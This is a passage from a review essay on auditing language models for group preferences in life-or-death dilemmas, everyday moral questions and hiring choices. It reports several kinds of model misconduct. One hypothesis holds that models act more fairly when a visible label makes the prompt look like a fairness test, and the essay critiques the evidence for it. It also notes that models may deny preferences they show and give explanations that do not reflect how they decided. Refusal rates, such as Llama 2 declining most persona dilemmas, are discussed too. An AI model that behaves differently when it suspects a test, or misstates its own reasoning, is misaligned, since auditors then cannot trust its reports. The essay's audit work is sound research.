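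### Refusals and the dilemmas that remain

The comparison of personas is much less reliable for Llama 2, because the model often did not choose whom to save. The table gives the share of valid answers for some personas.

| Persona | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 86.0% | 93.2% |
| Less educated | 97.1% | 98.7% | 75.9% |
| Progressive | 92.5% | 97.0% | 36.2% |
| Woman | 94.6% | 97.8% | 17.1% |
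| Man | 96.6% | 98.7% | 11.4% |
| Conservative | 97.4% | 99.8% | 7.2% |
| Very religious | 89.9% | 94.1% | 6.0% |

Llama 2's preferences as a conservative are therefore based on about 720 of the 10,000 dilemmas, and its preferences as a progressive on about 3,600. The dilemmas it answered are probably not a random sample, because a model may answer when one option seems clearly better and refuse when only the characters' age or gender differs.

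Suppose a model gets 1,000 dilemmas about age and answers only the 300 in which the elderly people are crossing illegally. If it spares the young in 270 of them, the AMCE for youth is 0.80. If it would have split the other 700 evenly, the true figure is 0.24. The refusals make a preference for law-abiding pedestrians look like a preference for the young.

The wording of the prompt can also affect whether a model gives usable answers at all. In Kim and colleagues' test, a small Llama 2 model without a persona answered 93% of dilemmas. Vida and colleagues tested the same model and two larger versions, and did not get a single usable session from any of them. One invalid answer made a whole session of 13 unusable, but at a rate of 93% per answer, about 40% of sessions should still have been complete. The prompt and the settings presumably account for the rest of the difference. In one refusal,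 Llama 2 wrote that it couldn't make decisions that result in death or harm to any living being.

Counting by session also makes some failure rates look worse than they are. Vida and colleagues report that 38% of sessions were invalid in Arabic, 30% in Korean and Portuguese, and 1% in English. These figures must leave out Llama 2, which failed in every language. If invalid answers occur independently, a 38% failure rate for sessions means that fewer than 4% of answers were invalid. But comparisons between languages still use a more selective set of dilemmas in Arabic than in English.

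Some researchers repeat the question when a model doesn't give a valid answer. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, retried up to ten times whenever a model refused or, more often, used the wrong format. Most of their models needed fewer than two attempts on average, so retrying probably changed little. With a more reluctant model, though, it could hide many refusals. If a model gives a valid answer only 10% of the time, ten attempts will produce one in about 65% of cases, and the data will show a choice even though the model nearly always declines to make one.

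### Choosing whom to help and whom to harm

*Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Xu, Zhu and Yan, 2026) varies whether being chosen helps or harms the person. In the two protective dilemmas, the model can take one passenger into a car on a snowy night, or one swimmer into a boat. In the two harmful dilemmas, it must throw someone out of an overloaded hot-air balloon, or choose whom to hit when a car's brakes fail. The people differ in one or two of seven respects: age, gender, clothing, colour, race, looks and disability. These cover 20 attributes, such as being 8, 35 or 70 years old. Nine models gave 50,400 answers.

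The main measure is how often a model picks the person with each attribute, excluding answers that choose nobody. With three people to choose from, an indifferent model would pick each a third of the time. The researchers also report how much these rates vary over five rounds, and how often the model chooses nobody. They call this abstention rate "ethical sensitivity".

Xu and colleagues conclude that all the models tend to favour people described as modestly dressed, Black, good-looking or disabled. The models least favour people in luxury clothing and those described as "yellow", unpleasant-looking or non-disabled.

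A position effect could explain much of this. Modest, Black and good-looking come first in the paper's list of attributes for their category, and luxury, yellow and unpleasant-looking come last. The paper does not mention shuffling the order, and it acknowledges that the prompts did not vary. If the prompts followed the list, a model that tends to pick the first person would produce the same three preferences. This tendency would not explain the preference for disabled people, who come second of two, but the disability prompts are flawed in another way because they mention three people and give only two descriptions.

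The two harmful dilemmas also gave conflicting results. Models mostly chose to throw the 70-year-old and the person in luxury clothing out of the balloon, but when the brakes failed, they mostly chose to hit the 8-year-old and the modestly dressed person. Using only one of these dilemmas would have led to the opposite conclusion about age from using only the other. Xu and colleagues take the conflict as evidence that decisions about harm depend heavily on context. But the 8-year-old and the modestly dressed person were again listed first, so order may also have played a part.

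The researchers compared models with downloadable weights (open models) and models available only through a company's service (closed models). They report that open models leaned more towards African, Black, disabled and androgynous people, while closed models showed weaker preferences when choosing whom to help and leaned towards good-looking, modest and masculine people in the harmful dilemmas. If f is the share of choices that fall on an attribute, their score for the comparison is

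score = (f for open models − f for closed models) ÷ (f for open models + f for closed models)

A positive score should mean that open models pick the attribute more often, but the caption to the published scores gives the opposite meaning. Also, in a harmful dilemma, being picked is bad for the person. The finding that the two kinds of model differ is therefore more reliable than any claim about which groups each kind favours.

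Models, especially open ones, abstained more often in the harmful dilemmas. They also abstained more often when the people differed in gender, colour or race than when the difference was in age, clothing or looks. The main measure leaves out abstentions, so the results on race and gender rest on fewer, and probably less typical, answers than those on clothing.

### Exchange rates between lives

An acceptance rate doesn't show how strong a preference is. A model that always saves a woman over a man might still save two men over one woman. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this strength by varying the number of lives on each side. They called the result an exchange rate, the number of lives from one group that a model treats as equal to one life from another.

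They described two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of people from one country or a different number from another, and asked which "implied state of the world" the model would prefer. The model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers sampled repeated answers and asked each question in both orders. They then gave every outcome a score, or utility, that best explained the choices. In their statistical model, each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and

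probability of preferring x to y = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the same bell-curve function as in the side-by-side hiring tests. For each group, they then fitted a curve showing how utility grows with the number of lives N:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here b reflects how much the model favours the group, and a how much it responds to numbers. The exchange rate comes from finding the numbers at which two groups' utilities are equal. If both groups have the same a, then

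lives from group 1 equal to one life from group 2 = exp[(b₂ − b₁) ÷ a]

Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's preferences weighted about 10 American lives the same as one Japanese life, and about 10 Christian lives the same as one atheist life. American lives also ranked below Chinese lives, which ranked below Pakistani lives. The researchers add that the model may deny these preferences if asked directly.

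Under this formula, a model can have a high exchange rate without a strong preference between groups if the number of people saved has little effect on its choices. Suppose b differs by 0.7 between two groups. The rate is about 1.4 to 1 if a is 2, but about 10 to 1 if a is 0.3. The exchange rate alone therefore doesn't show whether a model values one group far more or hardly distinguishes between saving one person and saving ten.

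### The dispute over the wording

A critic reran the released code and argued that the question was ambiguous. The model had to choose which of two outcomes was preferable, but the prompt didn't state what would happen to the people in the other one. A model could therefore judge which outcome would be better news. News that someone in the United States has survived malaria, for example, is partly bad, since malaria is rare there and a case might mean an outbreak.

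The critic therefore revised each option to state who would die as well as who would be saved, so that saving 600 Christians explicitly meant that 500 Muslims would die, and vice versa. GPT-4o's rates then moved much closer to 1.

| | Original wording | Deaths spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| American lives equal to one Japanese life | 6.2 | 1.7 |
| Japanese lives equal to one Nigerian life | 1.9 | 1.2 |
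| Christian lives equal to one atheist life | 5.9 | 1.4 |
| Atheist lives equal to one Muslim life | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The order of the groups stayed the same, but the size of the differences changed. Spelling out the deaths may have made the model give more weight to numbers, which would lower the rates even if its preference between groups had not changed.

Mantas Mazeika, the paper's first author, replied that the researchers had meant to compare states of the world and had not designed the options to be mutually exclusive. He agreed that they should have made this clearer, but argued that the new wording describes different states, so the utilities need not match. He later wrote that the prompts about terminal illness do imply a choice between the two groups, because they describe people "who would otherwise die". The critic answered that this contradicted the first reply and that, according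 to the published code, the main chart seemed to be based on prompts without that phrase, and the two did not reach agreement.

Mazeika also conceded that the models have no single utility function, and reported that exchange rates came much closer to 1 when a model could reason before answering. He likened this to the difference between people's quick and considered judgements. He gave no figures in that discussion, but if the finding holds, rates from one-letter answers are a poor guide to models that reason first, as most leading models now can.

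Mazeika and colleagues had done their own checks on wording. Utilities correlated strongly across seven languages, changes in punctuation and spelling, different option labels, and small changes to the question. These checks are consistent with the critic's results. A high correlation means that a model ranks outcomes in much the same way each time, which the critic also found, but the ratio between the values it places on two groups' lives can still change.

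### Newer models and the same people under two names

A pseudonymous blogger later applied a similar method to models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 valued a white life at an eighth of a Black life and an eighteenth of a South Asian one. GPT-5 valued all the non-white groups almost equally, but valued white lives at a twentieth of theirs. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar pattern. Every model preferred saving women to saving men, though by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two-thirds of a woman, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. Only Grok 4 Fast came close to equality on both race and sex. The blogger suspected, without direct evidence, that its developer had trained it to do so.

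The immigration results are the best reason to doubt that these figures measure how much the model values different people. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" highest of all the categories in that test and "illegal aliens" second from the bottom. The two terms describe essentially the same people, so the model must have been reacting to the wording. Opponents of such immigration use the term "illegal aliens", and a model that has learned its hostile associations could rank the option lower without having a settled view on whose life matters more.

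That problem is less obvious with "white" and "Black", but those words also carry associations from the texts they appear in. An auditor could test for this by describing each group in several ways, for example by ancestry, and checking whether the exchange rate stays the same.

### Preferences, wording and ties

A forced choice may reveal a stable preference, but it may also reflect the wording, or a near-tie that the model always breaks in the same direction. If a model assigns a probability of 51% to saving the woman and 49% to saving the man, the AMCE for women is 0.02 when the researcher samples its answers, but 1 at temperature zero. Vida and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so large effects in their results may come from very slight preferences.

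Changing the number of people on each side is a good test of how strong the preference is, provided the model responds to the numbers. When the prompt states the deaths explicitly, GPT-4o trades about 1.7 American lives for one Japanese life, so it should save two Americans over one Japanese person. The preference would then decide few cases other than those with equal numbers. At the original rate of about 6, GPT-4o would save one Japanese person over five Americans.

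Presenting the options in both orders helps to identify ties, although researchers disagree about what the answers mean. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose "B". Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose. As evidence, they show that averaging over the two orders makes the utilities better at predicting other choices. But averaging would also help if the preference for a letter meant nothing. Letting the model answer that it has no preference would be a more direct test, though the model might use that option to avoid the question.

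Researchers also can't rely on a model's explanation to learn how it decided whom to save. Samway and colleagues sorted the reasons models gave in 640 dilemmas into those about consequences, such as saving more lives, and those about duties, such as protecting the vulnerable. Models mostly cited duties when they reasoned before choosing, and consequences when they explained a choice afterwards. If the reasons depend on when the model is asked for them, at least some don't describe how it reached its decision.

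For GPT-4o, the evidence supports a fairly stable ranking of some nationalities and religions, but not any particular exchange rate between them. The ranking held under a rewording that shrank the differences by more than two-thirds in the largest cases.

The hiring tests show that such a rate is a poor guide to a model's other decisions. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both valued white lives far below others in the blogger's test. Judging by those exchange rates, white job applicants would have almost no chance with either model. But when Gao and colleagues had the two models screen applications, the gaps in favour of Black names were 1.04 and 0.37 percentage points. The results don't contradict each other, because names are a weaker cue than an explicit label and a phone screen doesn't force a choice between two people.

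## Everyday moral dilemmas with two possible answers

In a hiring audit, "yes" is good for the applicant. In an everyday moral dilemma, the model accepts or rejects an action, and the same answer can help the person described in one dilemma and harm the person in another. For example, staying silent protects a friend who bullies students but harms a wrongly accused colleague. Researchers therefore have to label which option benefits the person described before they calculate an acceptance rate. A model that generally leans towards "no" or towards doing nothing will look lenient in some dilemmas and harsh in others, whoever the person is.

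### Leanings towards "no" and towards inaction

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families with a representative sample of 285 people in the US on 22 realistic dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than people in dilemmas between self-interest and the common good. In dilemmas between a moral rule and the greater good, they showed a stronger omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. In a second study with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues varied the wording of the question but kept the physical action the same. All the models except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", but people did not.

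*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song et al., 2026) tests omission bias on more dilemmas by writing each one in two versions. In one dilemma, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. The first version asks whether to tell the friend to do it, and the second asks whether to stop a friend who is about to. To end the deer's suffering, a model has to answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. If it answers "no" to both, it chooses inaction each time even though this leads to opposite outcomes, which counts as omission bias.

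Across eight models, the share of dilemmas with two "no" answers ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma-3-12B. Larger models had lower rates than smaller ones from the same family. The average was 30%, but Lee and colleagues had selected dilemmas likely to bring out the bias. In a random sample of all their valid dilemmas, the average was about 17%. Their design also can't separate a preference for inaction from a preference for the word "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions.

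In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tried to separate the possible causes in ten newer models. The prompts asked either "do you approve?" or "do you oppose?", and listed either "yes" or "no" first. With "yes" listed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning endorsed the same course of action 91 percentage points less often when endorsing it meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". Avoidance of the word "yes" accounted for 70 of these points, and the word's position accounted for the other 21.

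Other prompts replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning showed almost no preference between "yes" and "no", but with neutral labels it was 42 points more likely to choose a course of action when that meant affirming the question's proposition than when it meant rejecting it. So there is no general leaning towards "no" that a researcher could subtract from the results.

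These leanings were strongest where a model was nearly undecided between the two options and mostly disappeared where it clearly favored one. To address this, Huang lets the model state its decision in its own words and has a second model classify it. Two classifying models agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored.

This kind of leaning largely cancels out when comparing groups, because both versions of a matched pair contain the same question. But if the model answers "no" to nearly everything, the gap between groups will be small, as in the hiring tests.

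### Asking what is permissible and what to do

In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop the trolley is to push someone in front of it. Researchers call the choice that saves more lives "utilitarian". Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering gave more utilitarian answers than GPT-4o, which was not trained to do so.

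Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated their experiment with four OpenAI models and varied the prompt. The original prompt named the trolley problem without describing it and asked "Should I pull the lever?" Each cell in the table gives the share of "yes" (utilitarian) answers in 100 attempts.

| Wording | GPT-4o, trolley | GPT-4o-mini, footbridge | o3-mini, footbridge |
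|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 7% | 2% |
| "No" listed before "yes" | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Scenario described in full | 100% | 0% | 71% |
| "Is it morally permissible…?" | 99% | 92% | 53% |

GPT-4o's 14% reflected refusals and answers without a clear decision, which made up 69% of its answers to the original prompt, rather than a moral objection to pulling the lever. Himmelreich attributes this to the request for advice, which may trigger the model's safety training. But the request for advice can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o always answered "yes" to the version with a full description, which changed only the opening of the prompt and still asked for advice.

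The two questions also differ in meaning, since an action can be permissible without being advisable, so GPT-4o-mini's 92% and 7% on the footbridge may be consistent. However, the model also answered "yes" to the trolley problem when Himmelreich reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no", which suggests it was responding to the word rather than its meaning. In the test by Lee and colleagues, it answered "no" to both versions of 45% of the dilemmas.

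Even identical prompts gave different results over time. GPT-4o answered "yes" to the original trolley question 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 and 14% of the time nine days later, although the model's version number had not changed. An audit that tests one group one week and another group the next could mistake this change for a difference between the groups. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers also shifted when they relabelled the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)".

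### Labelled groups and groups hidden in a puzzle

The 100 dilemmas of Shafiei and colleagues come with human labels for the option that benefits the person described. The 14 models answered each dilemma in three conditions:

- With no group stated, the model gives its baseline decision.
- With labels, the prompt states the gender and race of each of the four people who might be the person described.
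- With puzzles, the model has to work out the same genders and races from clues such as "A is not a woman" and "Exactly 2 people are Asian".

The groups were men, women and non-binary people, and Asian, Black, Hispanic, Muslim and White people. The main results use the hardest puzzles and prompts that state the bad consequences of each option. They cover 13 models, excluding Command R7B because it refused 91% of the questions with labels.

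The measures count how often a decision differs from the baseline:

- in-favour rate = switches to the option that benefits the person ÷ cases where the baseline was the other option
- against rate = switches away from the option that benefits the person ÷ cases where the baseline was that option
- net rate = in-favour rate − against rate
- Cue Visibility Gap = net rate with labels − net rate with puzzles

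A positive Cue Visibility Gap means the model treats a group less favourably when it has to infer the group than when it can read a label. The gap compares one group under these two conditions, not the acceptance rates of two groups.

Grok 4.1's decisions about men show how the calculation works.

| | Labels | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| In-favour rate | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Against rate | 17.5% | 35.2% |
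| Net rate | +13.5 | −3.7 |

The published net rates come from unrounded figures. The Cue Visibility Gap is 13.5 − (−3.7) = 17.2 points. The in-favour rate hardly changed, so nearly all the gap comes from the against rate, which doubled.

The same pattern appears in the average across models and groups, but it is much smaller. The against rate was 4.4 points higher with puzzles than with labels, and the in-favour rate was 0.9 points higher. Shafiei and colleagues call the pattern "performative compliance". They think a visible label resembles a fairness test and triggers protective behaviour the model learned in training, and that this behaviour weakens when the label is removed.

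Not every model fits this pattern. Net rates were higher with puzzles than with labels for GPT-4o (by 4.0 points), GPT-OSS-20B (2.0 points) and Qwen3-235B (0.4 points). Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash became less favourable with puzzles, but mainly because their in-favour rates fell, by about 3.0 and 3.5 points respectively. Their against rates changed by about 1 point or less.

### The different denominators

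The in-favour and against rates are percentages of different sets of cases, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in the acceptance rate. If q is the share of baseline decisions that benefit the person, then

acceptance rate = q × (1 − against rate) + (1 − q) × in-favour rate

In most of the dilemmas, the person described has behaved badly, and the models' baseline decisions benefit that person only about 35% of the time (29% for Grok 4.1). Using 29% for the questions about men, Grok 4.1's acceptance rate is about 46% with labels and 41% with puzzles. The Cue Visibility Gap of 17.2 points therefore corresponds to a fall of about 5 points in the acceptance rate.

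The sign of the net rate can also be misleading about whether a model favoured or disfavoured a group. With puzzles, Grok chose the option that benefits the man 41% of the time, compared with 29% when the prompt mentioned no group, yet its net rate for men is negative.

Across the 13 models, the same calculation gives average acceptance rates of roughly 35% with no group stated, 40% with labels and 39% with puzzles. Hiding the label lowered the acceptance rate by about 1 percentage point. The rise in the against rate does not come from the denominators, since each rate is a correct percentage of its own cases. But the net rate gives the against rate more weight than its share of the decisions justifies, which makes the overall change look larger.

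### Differences between the groups

The shift was similar for nearly all groups, whereas discrimination would require the models to treat some groups worse than others. The table gives the average net rates in percentage points.

| Group | Labels | Puzzles | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | +0.5 | −2.7 | 3.2 |
| Women | +2.8 | −0.9 | 3.7 |
| Non-binary people | +3.1 | −0.5 | 3.6 |
| Asian | +3.9 | +0.3 | 3.6 |
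| Black | +1.9 | −1.4 | 3.3 |
| Hispanic | −0.1 | −5.1 | 5.0 |
| Muslim | +2.2 | −0.9 | 3.1 |
| White | +2.8 | −0.1 | 2.9 |

Women's lead over men was 2.3 points with labels and 1.8 points with puzzles, so hiding the labels did not reveal a larger gender gap. White people's lead over Black people grew by less than half a point. The main exception was White people's lead over Hispanic people, which grew from 2.9 to 5.0 points.

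For every group, more models became less favourable than became more favourable, but the result was significant only for women (11 of 13 models, p = 0.022). It would not remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for eight groups. The evidence therefore supports a small general shift against the person described more than it supports hidden bias against particular groups.

### Whether the missing label explains the shift

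Shafiei and colleagues first checked whether the results came from models misreading the puzzles. They limited the comparison to people whose gender and race the model had identified correctly, and the results did not change. This rules out mistaken identity as the cause, but the restriction could hardly have changed the results, because nearly every readable solution was correct. The check also doesn't show whether solving a puzzle affects the moral decision that follows.

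To test that, the researchers gave six models equally difficult puzzles about favourite numbers and letters, and used first names to indicate each person's group. For three smaller models (Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen3 VL 8B), these irrelevant puzzles reproduced 85% to 100% of the original shift. Shafiei and colleagues accept that reasoning load explains most of the gap in these three models, two of which had the largest gaps among the 13.

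For DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, the irrelevant puzzles reproduced only 19% and 33% of the shift. The researchers conclude that the missing label explains most of the rest. But the prompts with irrelevant puzzles also had names instead of labels. If removing the label were enough to weaken a model's protective behaviour, these prompts should have produced the shift too, unless names trigger that behaviour as well as labels do.

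A separate test with names and no puzzle makes that hard to believe for Gemini. Its net rate was +11.4 with labels, −17.5 with names alone, and +10.4 with names and an irrelevant puzzle. The paper doesn't explain why adding a puzzle about numbers and letters would restore the favourable treatment. GPT-OSS-20B's results also conflict. Compared with its net rate with labels, its rate was slightly higher when a puzzle hid the groups but 25 points lower when names indicated them.

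Another possible explanation is that longer and more complicated prompts make a model's decisions less stable. Even at temperature zero, which the researchers used, a small change in the prompt can reverse a close decision. If all decisions were equally easy to reverse, the in-favour and against rates would rise by the same amount. When the researchers left the consequences out of the prompts, the increases were close to equal. Using puzzles instead of labels raised the in-favour rate by about 2.7 points and the against rate by 3.6. Grok's gap for men also disappeared, with net rates of −1.5 for labels and −1.3 for puzzles.

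When the prompts included the consequences, the against rate rose much more than the in-favour rate, so equal instability can't explain the main result, but unequal instability could. Suppose 30% of the baseline decisions that benefit the person are close calls, but only 10% of the others are. A disturbance that reverses half of the close calls would raise the against rate by 15 points and the in-favour rate by 5, whether or not the person's group affected the decisions. This is plausible because models usually decide against the person in these dilemmas, so their decisions in the person's favour may be less certain. Huang's finding that the form of a question matters most near a tie also supports this explanation.

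The Grok example is also fragile for other reasons. It is the largest of 39 gender gaps (13 models and three genders), and based on the published uncertainties it is about 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is not unusual for the largest of so many. All the puzzles in the main test had the same pattern of solutions. When the researchers tried two other patterns on some of the same dilemmas, Grok's average net rate rose from −5.1 to +27.8 and +24.2, far above its +7.4 with labels. These samples were small, but they show that an irrelevant feature of the puzzle can matter more than whether the prompt has labels.

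Performative compliance also suggests that models with more safety training should have larger gaps, because they have more protective behaviour to lose. Shafiei and colleagues tested this and found a weak relationship in the opposite direction. They scored each model's safety training on a rough three-point scale, so the result is only slight evidence against their explanation.

The experiment shows that an audit can give different results when groups are labelled than when the model has to infer them. The researchers did not measure whether models recognise a test, so the experiment doesn't establish that models behave fairly because they recognise one. A more direct control would keep the labels visible and add an irrelevant puzzle. If the against rate still rose, a missing label could not be the reason.

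### Judging, predicting and deciding

Shafiei and colleagues asked which option someone should follow. A model may answer differently when asked what people usually do, or what it would do itself. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) compares six models' answers to these three kinds of question. Each of its 1,296 prompts describes someone who witnesses an assault, a burglary or a fraud. The offence has four levels of severity, and the offender ranges from a stranger to a member of the witness's family. The prompt then asks whether it is right to report the offence, whether people report it, or whether "you" report it.

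All six models nearly always judged that reporting the offender was right, with median rates above 90%. They predicted that people would report much less often, and these predictions depended heavily on how close the witness was to the offender. In one example, a witness sees their best friend burgling a home. OpenAI's o3-mini answered that reporting the friend is right, but that people don't do it, because loyalty may outweigh the duty to report. When asked what they would do themselves, the models gave answers closer to their moral judgements than to their predictions of human behaviour.

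A general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" is unlikely to explain these differences, because "yes" meant reporting in all three questions. The model's "own decision" is only an answer to a hypothetical question, and a model that can contact the authorities might act differently.

The experiment did not vary the offender's race or gender, but the distinction between predicting what people would do and recommending what to do matters for audits that do vary them. A model that predicts people would report a Black neighbour more often than a white one may be describing human prejudice accurately, and it might still recommend the same action in both cases. If it advises the user to report only the Black neighbour, the model itself is treating the two differently.

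## Models compared before and after post-training

Several of the hiring audits suggested that post-training caused the gaps they found in favour of women and minorities, but they tested only post-trained models. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports 22 gender biases across six models, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. It lists overcorrection as a possible cause and suggests testing this by checking whether models also favour women in stereotypically male occupations, or by comparing a base model with its post-trained version.

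The base model and the post-trained model have the same architecture and were pretrained on the same text, so a difference in their decisions should come from post-training. The comparison doesn't show which part of post-training is responsible, because developers usually release only the base model and the final model. Many base models also barely take an applicant's qualifications into account, so a small gap in a base model's decisions may only mean that it is choosing almost at random.

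Suppose a base model choosing between a man and a woman picks at random nine times in ten, and in the other cases uses the résumés and picks the woman 60% of the time. It will choose women in 51% of all cases and men in 49%, a gap of 2 points. If post-training only stopped the random picking, the gap would grow to 20 points, even though the model's preference had not changed.

### Stated groups in 177 occupations

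Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 20 post-trained models and nine base models. They formed ten pairs, each matching a base model with a post-trained version of it; two pairs share a base model. They used US labour statistics to generate candidates for 177 occupations, with randomly drawn education, grades, experience and skills. Each résumé had a section stating the candidate's gender and race (Black or White), and whether they reported a disability. Each model made 70,800 choices between two different candidates for a job, and had to answer "1" or "2" each time.

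Because the candidates differed in qualifications as well as group, the researchers used a regression to separate the effects:

log odds of choosing the first candidate = sum of (weight × difference between the candidates)

The differences cover gender, race, disability, five kinds of qualification, and position in the prompt. The weight for gender is the log of the ratio of a woman's chances to a man's when everything else is equal.

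The post-trained models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than non-disabled ones. When choosing between a woman and an equally qualified man, the models would pick the woman 53% of the time and the man 47%, a gap of about 6 percentage points. The gap is about 4 points in favour of Black candidates and 3 points in favour of non-disabled ones. All 20 post-trained models favoured women, and 18 favoured Black candidates. Some models favoured disabled candidates, while others favoured non-disabled ones.

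### Why 396% is a small change

Wang and colleagues report that post-training increased the advantage of women by 396%, the advantage of Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are relative to very small starting values. The table shows the gaps between two equally qualified candidates, calculated from the published weights for the ten matched pairs.

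| | Gap in base models | Gap after post-training | Growth in the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.3 points, in favour of women | 6.3 points, in favour of women | 396% |
| Race | 0.9 points, in favour of Black candidates | 4.8 points, in favour of Black candidates | 413% |
| Disability | 1.7 points, in favour of non-disabled candidates | 4.4 points, in favour of non-disabled candidates | 152% |

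The percentage increase is also imprecise because the starting value is small. The weight for women in base models is 0.026, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.017 to 0.034. If the post-trained weight stayed the same, the growth would be roughly 650% with a base weight at the low end of that interval and 270% with one at the high end. The increase of 5 points is more stable.

The weights on qualifications also grew, by 235% to 352%. An extra year of work experience raised a candidate's chance of being chosen over an otherwise equal rival from 50% to 52% in base models, and to 60% after post-training. The regression explains almost none of the base models' choices but a good deal of the post-trained models' choices (the pseudo R², a rough measure of fit, is 0.29).

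If post-training had only made the choices less random, all the weights should have grown by about the same factor. The weights for women and Black candidates grew somewhat more than the weight for any qualification, so post-training probably strengthened these two preferences, but by much less than fivefold. The weight against disabled candidates grew less than the weight for any qualification. In years of education, the advantage of being a woman rose from about 1.2 to 1.3 years, and the penalty for a disability fell from 1.6 years to 0.9.

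Disabled candidates lose more often after post-training, which is what matters to an applicant. But the base models were more biased against them relative to the weight they gave qualifications. Post-training may therefore mostly have made an existing disability penalty visible, and it is misleading to say that it created the penalty.

### The comparison with human employers

For human employers, Wang and colleagues rely mainly on a 2023 meta-analysis by Lippens and others, which covers 169 correspondence experiments in several countries. The model figures below are averages of the separate results for each post-trained model, so the figure for race differs slightly from the 8% above.

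| | Human employers | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more often | 13% more often |
| Black applicants, compared with white ones | 32% less often | 9% more often |
| Disabled applicants, compared with non-disabled ones | 41% less often | 6% less often |

The direction of these differences is more reliable than their size, because an employer in a correspondence experiment can call back both applicants or neither, while the models had to pick one. The size also depends on the benchmark. In the large US experiment by Kline and colleagues, employers contacted Black applicants only about 8% less often, and in a US experiment on disability the penalty was 26% instead of 41%. With any of these benchmarks, the models reverse the racial gap and shrink the disability penalty.

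### Evidence from training data and from inside the models

To find out why disabled candidates fared worst, the researchers examined Olmo 3, a family of models with public training data from the research institute AI2. They used language models to classify the 110,295 safety-related examples in one of its post-training datasets. About 4.6% mention disability, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The gap is larger among examples that advocate equal standing for the group, where disability appears 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race. Human annotators agreed with at least 98% of the classifications they checked.

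This fits the idea that the models learned less about treating disabled people fairly, but the evidence is only a correlation across three groups in one family of models. Nobody has added examples about disability and retrained the model to see whether the penalty shrinks. The amount of material also does not predict which group gained most. Race appears more often than gender in the examples about equality, yet women gained more than Black candidates across the ten pairs.

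The researchers also examined the activations inside Olmo-3-32B. They gave the model two White, male, non-disabled candidates, then changed one label for the first candidate. At each layer, they measured how far this moved the activations towards the answer "1". At the final layer, post-training raised this effect for women (+0.267) and Black candidates (+0.440) and lowered it for disabled candidates (−0.083). However, the measure at that layer is nearly the same as the model's answer, so it mostly confirms the behaviour instead of explaining it. Averaged over all layers, the shift for disability was the smallest of the three but still positive.

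Two further patterns in the hiring choices resemble those described in theories of human discrimination. Post-training increased the reward for general skills more for women, Black candidates and disabled candidates than for others. It also added a penalty for all three groups when a résumé showed no work experience. Wang and colleagues argue that disabled candidates fare worst in both respects, but the penalties for missing experience are too close to rank (−0.072 for disabled candidates and −0.067 for women, each with a standard error of about 0.02). For a disabled candidate with average qualifications, the two patterns add up to a small gain, so they can't explain why the overall penalty for disability grew. That increase has to come from the disability label itself.

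### Names, graduation years and older applicants

Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, ran a similar comparison with cues that a recruiter might see. They gave the base and post-trained versions of ten recent models from ten developers a vacancy and two short profiles listing a job title, degree, college, graduation year and skills. They kept one profile the same. In the other, they varied the name to suggest a Black or white man or woman, and the graduation year to suggest someone under 35 or over 45. They used names from the experiment by Kline and colleagues.

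They created ten such contests for each of 76 occupations, most of which require a bachelor's degree. Each contest had eight versions, and every model attempted each version 20 times, half in each order, for a total of 121,600 choices per model. The software allowed models to answer only with one of the two names, so even base models almost always gave a valid answer.

Post-training widened the acceptance-rate gap in favour of younger applicants over older ones by 3.6 percentage points, from 2.1 points in the base models to 5.7. The abstract describes this change as "3.6% less likely", but the figure is in percentage points. Eight of the ten models shifted against older applicants. IBM's Granite 4 shifted the most, from no gap to 10 points.

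The shifts on race and gender were smaller and less consistent. Post-training moved the models 1.5 points towards Black applicants, but the shift is close to zero without Gemma 3 and Granite 4. The base versions of these two models favoured white names by 7.1 and 6.5 points, and post-training removed these gaps. The shift towards women was 1.1 points, or 0.5 without Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 3.

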